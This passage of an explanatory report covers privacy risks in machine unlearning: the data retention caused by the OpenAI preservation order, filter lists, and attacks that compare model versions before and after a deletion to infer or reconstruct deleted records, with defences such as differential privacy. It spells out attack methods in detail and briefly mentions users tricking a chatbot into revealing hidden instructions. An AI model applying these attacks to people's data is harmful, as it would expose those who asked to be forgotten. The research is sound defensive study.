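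According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and the API through which other businesses use the models. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions or API customers whose contracts rule out any storage. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. If the patient had used a free account in June 2025 to collect evidence for a removal request and deleted the chat that evening, OpenAI would still have had to keep it. The order covered conversation logs, so it would not have applied to the forget set itself if the patient had sent that through a separate form.

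OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York set that date in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to a list of web domains, wherever their users were.

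In October 2025 OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September of that year. The period probably begins before the order because the company had not yet purged chats that people deleted in the 30 days before it. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data, and that the company would use the data only to meet legal obligations.

The agreement set no date for destroying the data, and the case was still awaiting a ruling in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The publishers had meanwhile asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A company in that position has a strong reason to keep more data than it needs. European law also permits some of this retention under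 its exception for legal claims.

### Filters and prompts that always need the data

A provider that doesn't change the model's parameters may have to store some of the patient's information for as long as the model is in use. *In-context unlearning* works through the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers. To make a model that classifies texts behave as if it had never seen a certain example, the provider puts the example in the prompt with a false label, followed by other examples with correct labels. Because the parameters stay the same, the provider has to include the example every time it wants this effect. The equivalent in a chatbot would be a hidden instruction not to mention the patient's epilepsy, which a user might trick the chatbot into repeating.

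A filter inspects the question or the answer instead. To block only statements that link the patient to epilepsy, it has to store both the name and the diagnosis, or something derived from them. If it stored only the name, it would also block harmless answers about the patient and answers about other people with the same name. The provider could replace each name with a *hash*, a fixed code computed from the text, so that a thief could not read the list directly. The thief could still compute the hashes of a million common names and see which ones matched.

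Filters are attractive because they can work well in tests. Newatia and colleagues compared RELOAD with ECO, which detects questions about the forgotten subject and scrambles them before they reach the model. The task was to forget 1 per cent of the invented authors in TOFU. They scored forgetting by the p-value of a statistical test comparing the model with a retrained one, where a value near 1 means no difference was detected. ECO scored 0.99 and RELOAD 0.40, while the original model scored 0.003. But anyone who ran the model without ECO could still retrieve the knowledge.

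A model's developer may also have to share a filter's list with the companies that deploy the model. CNIL notes that the most robust filters are part of the system around the model, and that the developer should give those companies the means to apply them. If 50 companies ran the model and each needed the list, the patient's name would be in 50 more places. CNIL also warns that such a list can change the pattern of a system's answers enough to reveal who has objected. For example, if a chatbot discusses everyone in a support group except one person, users could infer that this person objected.

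Filters can create further records when they log what they catch. The publishers suing OpenAI allege that it introduced a filter called "Bloom", which detected and recorded repeated text in ChatGPT's outputs, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). A similar log for the patient's filter would record every time the chatbot had been about to mention the epilepsy.

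At the assumed breach rate of 2 per cent a year, a filter list kept for five years has about a 9.5 per cent chance of being stolen, compared with 0.5 per cent for a file kept for three months. CNIL's suggestion of using a filter until the next retraining would limit this risk, but only if the provider does retrain and then deletes the list.

### What someone who could read everything would learn

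The usual definitions of unlearning apply only to the model, not to these copies. A provider could therefore meet the standard of exact unlearning while still storing the patient's six texts.

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, propose a definition that covers whatever the system stores. They consider an attacker who obtains the *state of the system* after unlearning, which includes the model, any stored records, and any intermediate models or statistics that the provider keeps for later use. Let $I(D, F)$ be the state after the system has trained on the data $D$ and processed a request to forget $F$. The system satisfies the definition if, for every $D$, there is a subset $D' \subseteq D$ such that, for every possible forget set $F$ and every set $Q$ of possible states,

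$$\Pr[I(D,F) \in Q] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[I(D' \setminus F, \varnothing) \in Q] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two states swapped. The empty set $\varnothing$ means that nobody has asked for anything. The attacker should find almost exactly what they would have found if the provider had trained on $D'$ without the patient's data and had never received a request. A leftover copy of the six texts violates this, because a system that had never held them could not be storing them.

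Lu and colleagues' definition is stricter than the usual one about storage but more lenient about the model. Suppose a provider has a million records, trains on a random 10,000 and deletes the rest. If the patient's record is among the 990,000 deleted, the provider need do nothing. If it is among the 10,000, the provider retrains on the other 9,999. This procedure fails the usual definition, because training from scratch without the patient's record would have drawn 10,000 records from the other 999,999. Lu and colleagues accept it because the attacker sees only a model and other people's records, and neither reveals anything about what the provider deleted.

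To justify the leniency, they prove that $D' \setminus F$ reveals no more about the forget set than the full retain set does, because it is part of the retain set and a part cannot carry more information than the whole. The provider must choose $D'$ without knowing who will request unlearning, or the choice itself could expose the patient. The guarantee is also only relative to what the retain set reveals. If another member's reply quotes the patient's post and stays in the data, the definition permits that leak, as the usual definition does.

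Lu and colleagues also cite a proof by Cherapanamjeri and others that, for some simple models, exact unlearning under the usual definition is possible only if the provider stores the entire dataset. These models include linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight boundary. Under the new definition, Lu and colleagues' algorithm for linear classifiers stores a number of records that grows more slowly than the dataset, because it trains on only the most informative records. This approach is harder to apply to large language models because developers train these models on nearly all the data they collect.

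The definition applies only after the provider has processed the request, so it does not limit how long the provider may hold the patient's file beforehand. It also does not cover someone who copied the original model earlier. The EDPB advises organisations to be able to demonstrate an erasure and to keep track of requests in case they have to restore a backup. Both require a record that this patient asked for something to be forgotten. If that record counts as part of the system, a provider that follows this advice cannot satisfy the definition.

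## Inferring that a record was deleted by comparing two versions of a model

Suppose ten people work in an office where the average salary is 50,000 euros. One of them asks the office to leave their salary out of its statistics, and the average of the other nine is 48,000. The ten salaries add up to 500,000 and the nine to 432,000, so the person who asked earns 68,000. Working this out requires both averages, because the first gives only the total for all ten people and the second leaves out the person who asked.

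The office has achieved exact unlearning, because 48,000 is the figure it would have published if the tenth person had never reported a salary. But that standard applies only to the unlearned model, so it doesn't protect the tenth person from someone who kept the first average. If the office had botched the removal and published 49,000, the tenth person would have been better protected, because a reader would have calculated the wrong salary, 59,000.

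Less precise figures also help. If the office rounded both averages to the nearest thousand, the missing salary could be anything from 58,500 to 77,500. If two people left at once, a reader would learn only their combined salary.

### How the attack works on a trained model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure this leak in machine-learning models, in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. They studied classifiers, which return a probability for each category a record might belong to. Their attacker can send records to the model and read the probabilities, but cannot see its parameters. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the provider trained the original model on it and later removed it.

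The attacker doesn't know in advance what a deletion looks like, so they practise on models of their own:

1. They collect data similar to the provider's and train 20 *shadow models*, imitations of the original model, on 5,000 records each.
2. For each shadow model, they choose 100 records and retrain once without each of them. This gives 2,000 pairs of models from before and after a deletion.
3. They run each deleted record through its pair and save both sets of probabilities. They do the same with records that neither model in a pair ever used.
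4. They train an attack classifier to tell the two groups apart.
5. They run the candidate record through the provider's original and unlearned models and give the results to the attack classifier.

The attacker has to turn the two sets of probabilities into input for the attack classifier. Suppose a model with three categories gives a record the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before the deletion and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after it. The attacker can join them into a list of six numbers, subtract them to get 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, or reduce them to a single distance, here about 0.24. Chen and colleagues also tried sorting the probabilities by size before joining or subtracting them, which improved the results. Joining worked better than subtracting on models that had overfitted, meaning they did much better on their training data than on new data, but worse on other models.

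The main experiments used five datasets: census records, US traffic accidents, Instagram check-ins in New York, handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The provider removed one record and retrained the model from scratch. The table gives each attack's *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen deleted record above a randomly chosen unused one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The third column shows how much the model overfitted.

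| Data | Model | Training accuracy minus test accuracy (percentage points) | Ordinary membership inference (AUC) | Comparing both versions (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Decision tree | 1.9 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Census | Small neural network | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Accidents | Decision tree | 2.1 | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Check-ins | Logistic regression | 6.9 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Check-ins | Small neural network | 25.5 | 0.553 | 0.619 |
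| Digits | Small image network | 0.3 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Photographs | ResNet50, a large image network | 38.3 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Photographs | DenseNet, a large image network | 46.5 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The shadow models did not need to share the target model's data source or even its type. When Chen and colleagues trained the shadow models on New York check-ins and attacked a decision tree trained on Los Angeles check-ins, the AUC fell only from 0.944 to 0.931.

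### Why models that generalise well can lose the most

Ordinary membership inference exploits overfitting. A model that generalises well treats training records and new records almost alike, so one version of it reveals little about who was in the training data. Comparing two versions doesn't depend on overfitting, because the attacker tests the same record on both and looks for a change. The people in the census data had almost complete protection from the ordinary attack on the decision tree, but deletion removed most of that protection.

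This holds only for some types of model. The neural networks that overfitted least, those trained on census records and digits, hardly leaked at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that decision trees are so vulnerable because removing one record can change how the tree branches. The highest score in the table comes from data whose records describe places rather than people.

Later work suggests, by contrast, that neural networks leak less when they generalise well. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) built an attack that sorts records into deleted, retained and never used. They scored it by F1, which combines how many records of each kind an attack finds with how often it is right. Random guessing among three equal groups scores about 33 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the attack scored 37.5 per cent when both versions of the network generalised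 well and 53.4 per cent when both overfitted. Chatbots are neural networks too, so good generalisation may also give them some protection.

An attack with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of those tested were deleted. Suppose an attack detects 90 per cent of deleted records and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If a clinic has deleted ten people's records and the attacker tests 10,000 candidates, the attack would flag about nine of the ten along with about 500 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of those flagged would have been deleted. The same attack would be much more useful to an employer who already thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular applicant's record was deleted, because a positive result would raise that probability to about 95 per cent.

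### Deleting many records at once

Processing deletion requests in batches also makes it harder to see what any one deletion did. Chen and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model trained on the New York check-ins. The attack's AUC was 0.972 when the provider removed one record and 0.842 when it removed ten of the 5,000 records (0.2 per cent) at once. The attack was also less effective when the provider released several unlearned models between the two times the attacker accessed the model, because the attacker then saw the combined effect of all the deletions.

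If the patient's request waits in a queue, thieves have longer to steal the forget set, but other people's deletions help to hide the patient's.

It is uncertain whether deleting records in batches helps protect them when the model is a neural network. When Fu and colleagues increased the forget set from 0.1 to 40 per cent of the training data, their attack became more accurate. One likely explanation is that removing a single image changes a large network less than the random variation between training runs does, while removing thousands shifts the model's outputs on all of them in a similar way. But the attack became less accurate when deleted records were a much smaller share of the records it was classifying, as they would be in practice.

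Splitting the training data into shards doesn't reliably help either. Chen and colleagues found that their attack was less effective when the data was split into five shards, and recommended sharding partly for this reason. But when Fu and colleagues adapted the attack to their three groups, it scored higher against sharding than against full retraining on two of three image datasets.

### Four defences and what they cost

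Chen and colleagues tested four ways to protect the check-in model, where one form of the attack scored 0.976 without any defence.

- **Publishing only the highest probabilities.** When the model returned only its top category and that category's probability, the attack still scored 0.947. This costs users some detail and protects almost nobody.
- **Publishing only the category.** The attack fell to 0.546, because removing one record rarely changes which category comes first. Users no longer learn how confident the model is, which matters if a doctor has to decide whether to order another test.
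- **Temperature scaling.** This makes a model's probabilities less extreme by dividing its raw scores by a constant. The attack fell to 0.635. The method works only for models whose last step turns raw scores into probabilities in the way neural networks usually do, so it cannot protect a decision tree.
- **Differential privacy.** The attack fell to 0.519 under a loose setting and 0.477 under a strict one, at some cost in accuracy.

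Publishing only the category has not stopped these attacks. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks under common conditions, because new attacks had tended to beat earlier ones in experiments designed by the researchers proposing them. Two attacks from 2022 need only the category. They borrow from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's answer. The attacker measures how much a record must be altered before its category changes, and uses that amount in place of the hidden probability. Against a retrained image network, these attacks reached AUCs of 0.952 and 0.933 on CIFAR-10, and 0.793 and 0.772 on chest X-rays.

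Under the same conditions, Chen and colleagues' attack with full probabilities scored only 0.660 on CIFAR-10 and 0.600 on the X-rays. Ordinary membership inference was close to guessing on both. The benchmark confirms that comparing versions reveals more than the original model alone, though Chen and colleagues' attack did much worse than on its easiest targets. Qian and colleagues also tested a newer defence that limits how much a model's internal representation retains about the deleted records. They judged that existing defences have only a limited effect.

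### A formal account of deletion inference

Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, asked whether an attacker can tell which of two training records the provider deleted. Their definition of *deletion inference* is a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the model:

1. The challenger draws a training set and shows the attacker two of its records, $e_0$ and $e_1$.
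2. The challenger trains a model $h$, and the attacker may question it.
3. The challenger tosses a coin, deletes one of the two records and retrains from scratch to get $h'$.
4. The attacker may question $h'$, but no longer $h$.
5. The attacker guesses which record is gone.

The attacker knows that the challenger has deleted something, but not what it was. An attacker who simply guesses wins half the time.

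The attack of Gao and colleagues needs no shadow models. For each record $e$, it computes how much the loss $\ell$ rose,

$$\delta(e) = \ell(h', e) - \ell(h, e),$$

and picks the record with the larger rise. To see why this should work, suppose that training always finds the model with the lowest total loss. The new model $h'$ has the lowest possible loss on the remaining records, so their total loss cannot rise when $h'$ replaces $h$. The old model $h$ had the lowest possible loss on all the records together, so the replacement cannot reduce the overall total. The deleted record's loss must therefore rise by at least as much as the losses of all the others fall:

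$$\delta(e) \ge -\sum_{e' \ne e} \delta(e') \ge 0.$$

The office average is a simple model of this kind, because the average is the number with the smallest total squared distance from the salaries. The salary of 68,000 was 18,000 away from the old average and is 20,000 away from the new one, so its squared distance rises by 76 million. The total squared distance for the other nine salaries falls by 36 million.

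The inequality concerns that total, so the attack can still pick the wrong person. The squared error rises by 104 million for a colleague who earns 75,000, so an attacker choosing between this colleague and the person who left would pick the colleague. Gao and colleagues could not prove in general when such mistakes are rare, and relied on experiments.

The attacker played the game 1,000 times against each model. On two small datasets, one of house prices and one of diabetes records, the attacker won 99.8 per cent of the games against linear regression and between 72 and 80 per cent against a neural network. On four classification datasets of 150 to 5,000 records, the attacker won every game against decision trees and between 54 and 93 per cent against a neural network. In a larger test on CIFAR images, the provider deleted 100 images at a time from training sets of 15,000 or more, and the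 attack still identified the deleted image in most pairs.

Reconstructing a deleted record is harder than winning this game, though *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) achieved it almost perfectly for linear regression.

### Exact and approximate unlearning compared

Fu and colleagues tested their three-way attack on full retraining, sharding and three approximate methods. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, it scored 80 per cent against retraining and 82 per cent against sharding. Among the approximate methods, it scored 75 per cent against gradient ascent and 74 per cent against SCRUB, which trains a new model to imitate the original on everything except the forget set. It did about as well against the third, which prunes the network, as against retraining.

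They attribute this to approximate methods leaving some of the deleted records' influence in place, which makes those records look more like retained ones. The botched office average of 49,000 protected the tenth person in the same way. A provider should not rely on this protection, because the remaining influence can expose the record to other attacks.

The same study attacked Pythia-70m, a small language model fine-tuned to classify text. After the provider removed 2 per cent of a set of sentences, the attack scored 74 per cent when the removal was done by retraining and 69 per cent when it was done by gradient ascent. Qian and colleagues also found that Chen and colleagues' attack worked on GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The patient's chatbot would be far larger than either model, and neither experiment measures how detectable the deletion of a single post among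 billions of pages would be.

### How differential privacy limits the leak

Suppose the office has 10,000 employees with salaries between 0 and 100,000 euros. Changing one salary can move the average by at most 10 euros. If the office adds random noise of about 10 euros to each average it publishes, the figures remain useful. An attacker who calculates a missing salary has to multiply both averages by about 10,000, which also multiplies the noise, so the answer is typically wrong by about 150,000 euros. With ten employees, the office would need noise of about 10,000 euros for the same protection, which would make the average nearly useless.

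Formally, a training procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S].$$

Suppose the provider trains the original model in this way, then removes the patient's record and retrains with fresh noise. The second model doesn't use the patient's record, so only the first can reveal that the patient took part. Anything an attacker observes from the pair is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as it would be if the patient had never been in the data. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an attacker who started at even odds could become at most 62 per cent sure that the patient took part. If the provider instead adjusts the original model using the patient's record, the second model may also depend on that record, and the bound for the pair is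 then the product of the two models' factors.

The bound also weakens with every earlier release that used the record. If the patient's post influenced $k$ versions, each with its own noise, the basic bound for all of them together is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. After twelve monthly versions at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is $e^6$, or about 403, which would let the same attacker become 99.8 per cent sure. More careful calculations give a bound that grows more slowly over many releases, but repeated releases still weaken the protection, just as someone who collects a hundred noisy averages of the same salaries can average most of the noise away.

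Other people's requests can also undermine a deletion. Suppose someone reads what the chatbot says about the patient and then asks the provider to delete their own reply to the patient's post. The remaining data then depends partly on the patient, even after the patient's record is gone. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that earlier methods can lose their deletion guarantees when people choose requests after seeing published models. Differential privacy can restore the guarantees, but *Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves a bound that again grows with the number of such requests.

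Gao and colleagues showed that sufficiently strong differential privacy rules out every attack in their game, which is its advantage over the other defences. Chen and colleagues showed that a defence stops one attack, but a better attack might still succeed. *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes adjusting the unlearned model until a simulated attacker who compares both versions can do no better than guess. The method balances this goal against how well the model forgets and performs.

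Differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, a small image network classified 68 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without protection and 50 per cent with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 5$. Their attack's success rate fell from 63 per cent to 35 per cent, close to guessing. *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, kept accuracy at 63 per cent but reduced the attack's success rate only to 44 per cent. For Pythia-70m, differential privacy at the same setting reduced accuracy from 46 to 31 per cent on a task with five categories, where random guessing would score about 20.

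These tests also show that the formal bound can be far from the result of an actual attack. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the bound permits a factor of 148, yet the attack nearly failed. To guarantee the patient meaningful protection, a provider would need a smaller $\varepsilon$ and would probably lose more accuracy, unless it had much more data.

### Who can obtain both versions

All these attacks need the original model or its earlier answers. A member of the public can save answers while the original is online, which is the situation Chen and colleagues had in mind, but they would have to ask about the right person before the deletion. A recruiter who had saved the chatbot's answer about the patient would already have the diagnosis. If the answer later changed, the recruiter might infer that the patient had requested a deletion, but the provider could also have added a filter or updated the model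 for some other reason. Chatbots usually return text without probabilities, which gives the recruiter less to compare.

Business customers may be able to wait until after a deletion to choose whom to investigate. Fu and colleagues point out that DataRobot and H2O.ai, which host models for others, support keeping several versions of a model. If a provider leaves the original available alongside the unlearned version, a customer can query both. The provider can prevent this by retiring the original, but that would somewhat inconvenience customers who built products on it.

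If a developer publishes an unlearned version of a downloadable model, anyone who kept the original can run both on any record and get exact probabilities from each. Limiting a chatbot's output or retiring the original doesn't prevent this. The developer of such a model has to build in protection before the first release, because adding noise only to the unlearned version leaves the original as revealing as before.

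Insiders have the easiest access, since the provider may keep snapshots of both versions. An engineer who also has the forget set can read the diagnosis there. Comparing the versions is more useful to an employee or intruder who can open the stored snapshots but not the support tickets. They could test the names of people they know. They might also learn about people who never requested deletion, since *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that deletions can expose the data that stays.

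## Reconstructing deleted records from the change in a classifier or regression model

In the office example, anyone with both averages could work out the missing salary without first guessing a figure to test. The same kind of subtraction works on *linear regression*, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a coefficient and adding the results. Neural networks are harder to attack in this way, but an attacker who has the model from before and after the deletion can sometimes recover a recognisable image.

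### Calculating a record deleted from a regression model

Suppose a clinic uses linear regression to predict how many days of work its patients will miss in a year. The only feature is the number of seizures each patient had minus the clinic's average.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures relative to average | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Days missed | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 17 |

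The best-fitting line predicts 10.2 days plus 3.2 days for each seizure above the average. Patient 5 asks for deletion, the clinic retrains, and the line becomes 10 days plus 3 days per seizure. The attacker sees both lines but none of the records.

Let each row of a matrix $X$ hold one record's features, including a constant 1 that gives the line its starting height, and let $Y$ hold the outcomes. Least-squares regression chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that solve $G\beta = X^\top Y$, where $G = X^\top X$. If the provider deletes a record with features $x$ and outcome $y$, the new coefficients $\beta'$ solve

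$$(G - xx^\top)\beta' = X^\top Y - xy.$$

Subtracting this from the first equation and rearranging gives

$$G(\beta - \beta') = x\,(y - x^\top\beta').$$

The bracket is a single number, the error that the new model makes on the deleted record. Multiplying the change in the coefficients by $G$ therefore gives a multiple of the deleted features. Statisticians usually write the same result in terms of the *residual* $e$, the original model's error on the record:

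$$\beta - \beta' = G^{-1}x\,\frac{e}{1-h}, \qquad h = x^\top G^{-1}x.$$

The *leverage* $h$ measures how strongly the record pulled the original line towards itself. For patient 5, $h = 0.6$. The original line's prediction for this patient was off by 0.4 days, so the new line's prediction is off by $0.4/(1-0.6) = 1$ day.

For the clinic, $G$ has 10 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared seizure counts add up to 10, there are five constants, and the seizure counts themselves add up to zero. Both coefficients fell by 0.2, so

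$$G(\beta - \beta') = (10 \times 0.2,\; 5 \times 0.2) = (2, 1).$$

The deleted record's first feature is twice its second. In general the attacker learns only this ratio, because a record with features (4, 2) and half the error would produce the same change. Here the second feature is always 1, so the deleted patient had two more seizures than average. The second entry also equals the new line's error for this patient, one day. The line predicts 16 missed days, so the patient missed 17.

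If patient 5 had missed exactly 16 days, as the line fitted to the other four records predicts, the deletion would have left the line unchanged and revealed nothing about their seizures.

### Estimating G from other people's data

The attacker normally doesn't have $G$, because it is a sum over the provider's private records. But they can estimate it from similar records, since each entry of $G$ is the number of records times an average over the population. A public sample of 50 comparable patients would give roughly 100 and 50 on the diagonal. Multiplying this estimate by the change gives (20, 10), which has the same ratio, so the attacker can still recover the seizure count by scaling the second entry to 1.

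*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* tested this attack on 2018 income data from the American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas. The researchers split each dataset in two, trained the target model on one half and gave the attacker the other. For each training record in turn, they deleted the record, fully retrained the model and tried to reconstruct the record. They scored each reconstruction by its *cosine similarity* to the deleted record, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional.

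The attack recovered the deleted records almost perfectly in all three states. It did much better than simply guessing the average public record or the public record on which the two models disagreed most. The remaining errors came from estimating $G$ and from ignoring a penalty the provider had used in training to keep the coefficients small. An attacker who knew $G$ and the penalty exactly would have made no errors.

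These models were simple and explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in income. A strong membership inference attack on the original models alone did little better than guessing, so a provider might reasonably have considered them safe to publish. But their simplicity made the deletion easier to reverse. Linear regression normally has a single best solution, so retraining adds no randomness and the deleted record accounts for the whole change.

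The method extends to models that have no exact formula for the change. When training has reached the lowest total loss, the gradients of all the records add up to zero. Removing one record leaves the others with a total equal to minus its gradient, and the parameters move until the total is zero again. For $n$ records, this gives the approximation

$$nH(\theta - \theta') \approx -\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\theta),$$

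where $H$, the *Hessian*, holds the second derivatives of the average loss and plays the part that $G$ plays in linear regression. The attacker estimates $H$ from public data, obtains the deleted record's gradient and works back to the record. In a classifier, the gradient also reveals the record's category, which has the only negative derivative, like "epilepsy" in the gradient-ascent example.

Many developers take a ready-made network that converts an image into a list of numbers and train only a final linear layer on those numbers. The attacker can recover the list for a deleted image, then search for an image that would produce it. The researchers tested a similar design, with fixed random functions in place of the ready-made network, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. Many of the reconstructions closely resembled the deleted images. The attack was weaker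 on some classifiers of income level. Against one type, a support vector machine using random functions, it did about as well as picking the public record on which the models before and after the deletion disagreed most.

The Hessian becomes impractical for large models because it has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, it would have a trillion entries, so the attacker has to approximate it.

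### Recovering images from a neural network

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, left the Hessian out and treated the difference between the two versions as a gradient. Their attacker runs the server that hosts a developer's model, so they have the parameters of both versions. They don't need any training data or knowledge of the unlearning method. The attack works as follows:

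1. Subtract one set of parameters from the other.
2. Start with an arbitrary image and compute the gradient it would produce in the original model.
3. Adjust the pixels so that this gradient points more nearly in the same direction as the difference, while penalising abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels.
4. Repeat until the image stops improving.

The attacker matches only the direction of the model's change because they don't know how large a step the provider took. This search relies on changing pixels gradually, which an attacker cannot do with words, so attacks on text need other methods.

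The main tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the larger photographs of STL-10. Hu and colleagues trained each network on 80 per cent of the training data, then on the private remainder, and then removed one image. After approximate unlearning, the attack usually produced a picture with a recognisable main object. It also recovered chest X-rays and numerical records from a German credit dataset with high fidelity.

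The unlearning method in these tests was unusually easy to attack because it adds a multiple of one gradient to the parameters, much like a single step of gradient ascent.

After exact unlearning the attack mostly failed, because random variation between training runs can hide the effect of one image. It sometimes worked when the private training set was tiny, and with eight images some recovered pictures were recognisable, including a deer. Hu and colleagues measured quality partly by LPIPS, a distance between images meant to match human perception, where 0 means identical. The average was 0.34 after exact unlearning and 0.32 after approximate unlearning. The score is only a rough guide to what an image reveals, since a picture that scored 0.56 still showed the outline of a cat.

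### A stronger test on more realistic unlearning

Most current unlearning methods also train on retained data. If $g_F$ is the gradient on the forget set and $g_R$ the gradient on the retained data, the change is roughly

$$\theta' - \theta \approx \eta\,(\alpha g_F - g_R),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight the provider gives to forgetting. An attacker who treats the whole change as the forget set's gradient is partly reconstructing other people's data.

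In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) built an attack that filters out much of $g_R$. The attacker computes gradients for 100 training images in both versions of the model and finds their main directions. Directions that remain prominent after unlearning probably come from retained data, so the attacker removes them. From what is left, the attacker keeps only the part that was prominent in the original model, then uses an image generator to help find an image whose gradient matches it.

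The test used ImageNet, a ResNet-18 network and an unlearning method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data. The attacker knew each image's category and reconstructed one deleted image at a time. Across 100 images, filtering raised the average *peak signal-to-noise ratio*, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 8.3 to 10.7 decibels. This corresponds to a drop in typical pixel error from about 40 to about 30 per cent of the full brightness range.

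This result clearly improves on the earlier attack, but the reconstruction is still a poor copy. The generator can add details that didn't come from the deleted record. If the attacker already knows that the image shows a dog, generating a convincing dog doesn't show that they have recovered this particular photograph. The experiment shows that mixing in retained data doesn't remove the signal, but the reconstructions are far less accurate than the nearly perfect ones possible with linear regression.

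### Inferring only the category

An ordinary user cannot see the model's parameters, and so cannot calculate how the deletion changed them, but may be able to find out which category the deleted records belonged to. For a classifier of medical images, the category could be the diagnosis.

In the test by Hu and colleagues, the user makes ten inputs for each category before the deletion. Each input starts as random noise, which the user adjusts through repeated queries until the original model is more than 99.9 per cent confident that it belongs to that category. After the deletion, the user submits the inputs again and looks for the category where the model's confidence has fallen most.

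The table shows how many of STL-10's ten categories the attack identified correctly when the provider removed images from one category at a time. Guessing would identify one on average.

| Share of the category removed | Approximate unlearning | Exact unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (about 5 images) | 9 | 3 |
| 50 per cent | 10 | 7 |
| All | 10 | 9 |

The private training set contained only 512 images, so even five were about 1 per cent of it. Deleting one record from a large dataset would probably change the model less.

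Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, studied attacks on a model that has forgotten a whole category. The attacker never saw the original model and has no training data. In a face-recognition system, for example, each category is one person, so identifying the forgotten category would reveal who had asked to be removed.

For each category, the attacker tries to create an input that the unlearned model confidently assigns to that category. This usually works for retained categories, even when the input looks like noise to a person. For a forgotten category, the model's confidence tends to stay low. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can follow gradients to improve each input. One who can only send queries keeps the best inputs, combines them and makes random changes.

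Across four image datasets and five unlearning methods, the attack that uses the model's parameters scored about 98 per cent when the model had forgotten one category, and the attack that uses queries scored about 77 per cent. Zheng and colleagues compare these scores with a guessing rate of 50 per cent, but that baseline is too low. The score is the share of all ten categories that the attacker correctly labels as forgotten or retained, so always answering "retained" would score 90 per cent. The result with parameters is still strong. The result with queries is hard to interpret, because an attack could score 80 per cent either by flagging the right category and two wrong ones, which would narrow the search from ten categories to three, or by missing the right category and flagging one wrong one.

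When the model had forgotten three categories, the scores were about 91 and 76 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for answering "retained" every time. In a test on photographs of house numbers, the attack with parameters became much less accurate once the model had forgotten more than four categories.

### Why small forget sets are easiest to reconstruct

If the clinic deletes several records at once, the regression formula becomes

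$$G(\beta - \beta') = \sum_{i} x_i\,(y_i - x_i^\top\beta').$$

When several records are deleted, the attacker must work them all out from the same one number per feature. Suppose two deleted patients had seizure counts of 2 and −2, and each missed one more day than the new line predicts. Their contributions are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which sum to (0, 2). Scaling this sum so that its second entry is 1 gives a seizure count of 0, which matches neither patient.

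Neural networks mix records in much the same way, because an unlearning step averages the gradients of the forget set. When Hu and colleagues removed 8, 16 or 32 images together, the attack recovered only a few of them well. From a batch of 128, it recovered some recognisable fragments, such as a cat's eye. They add that the attack's search is harder because the images give the same average gradient in any order.

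A larger forget set doesn't help much if its records share the sensitive detail. Suppose the clinic's data had a feature that is 1 for people with epilepsy and 0 for everyone else, and all six of the patient's records had a 1. The sum would mix their other features together, but after scaling, the epilepsy feature would still be 1 unless the errors cancelled. Deleting the six records together with those of people who don't have epilepsy would hide the diagnosis better.

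A larger forget set also doesn't reliably protect against membership inference, since Fu and colleagues found that deletions from neural networks were easier to detect when the forget set was larger.

### What the defences cost

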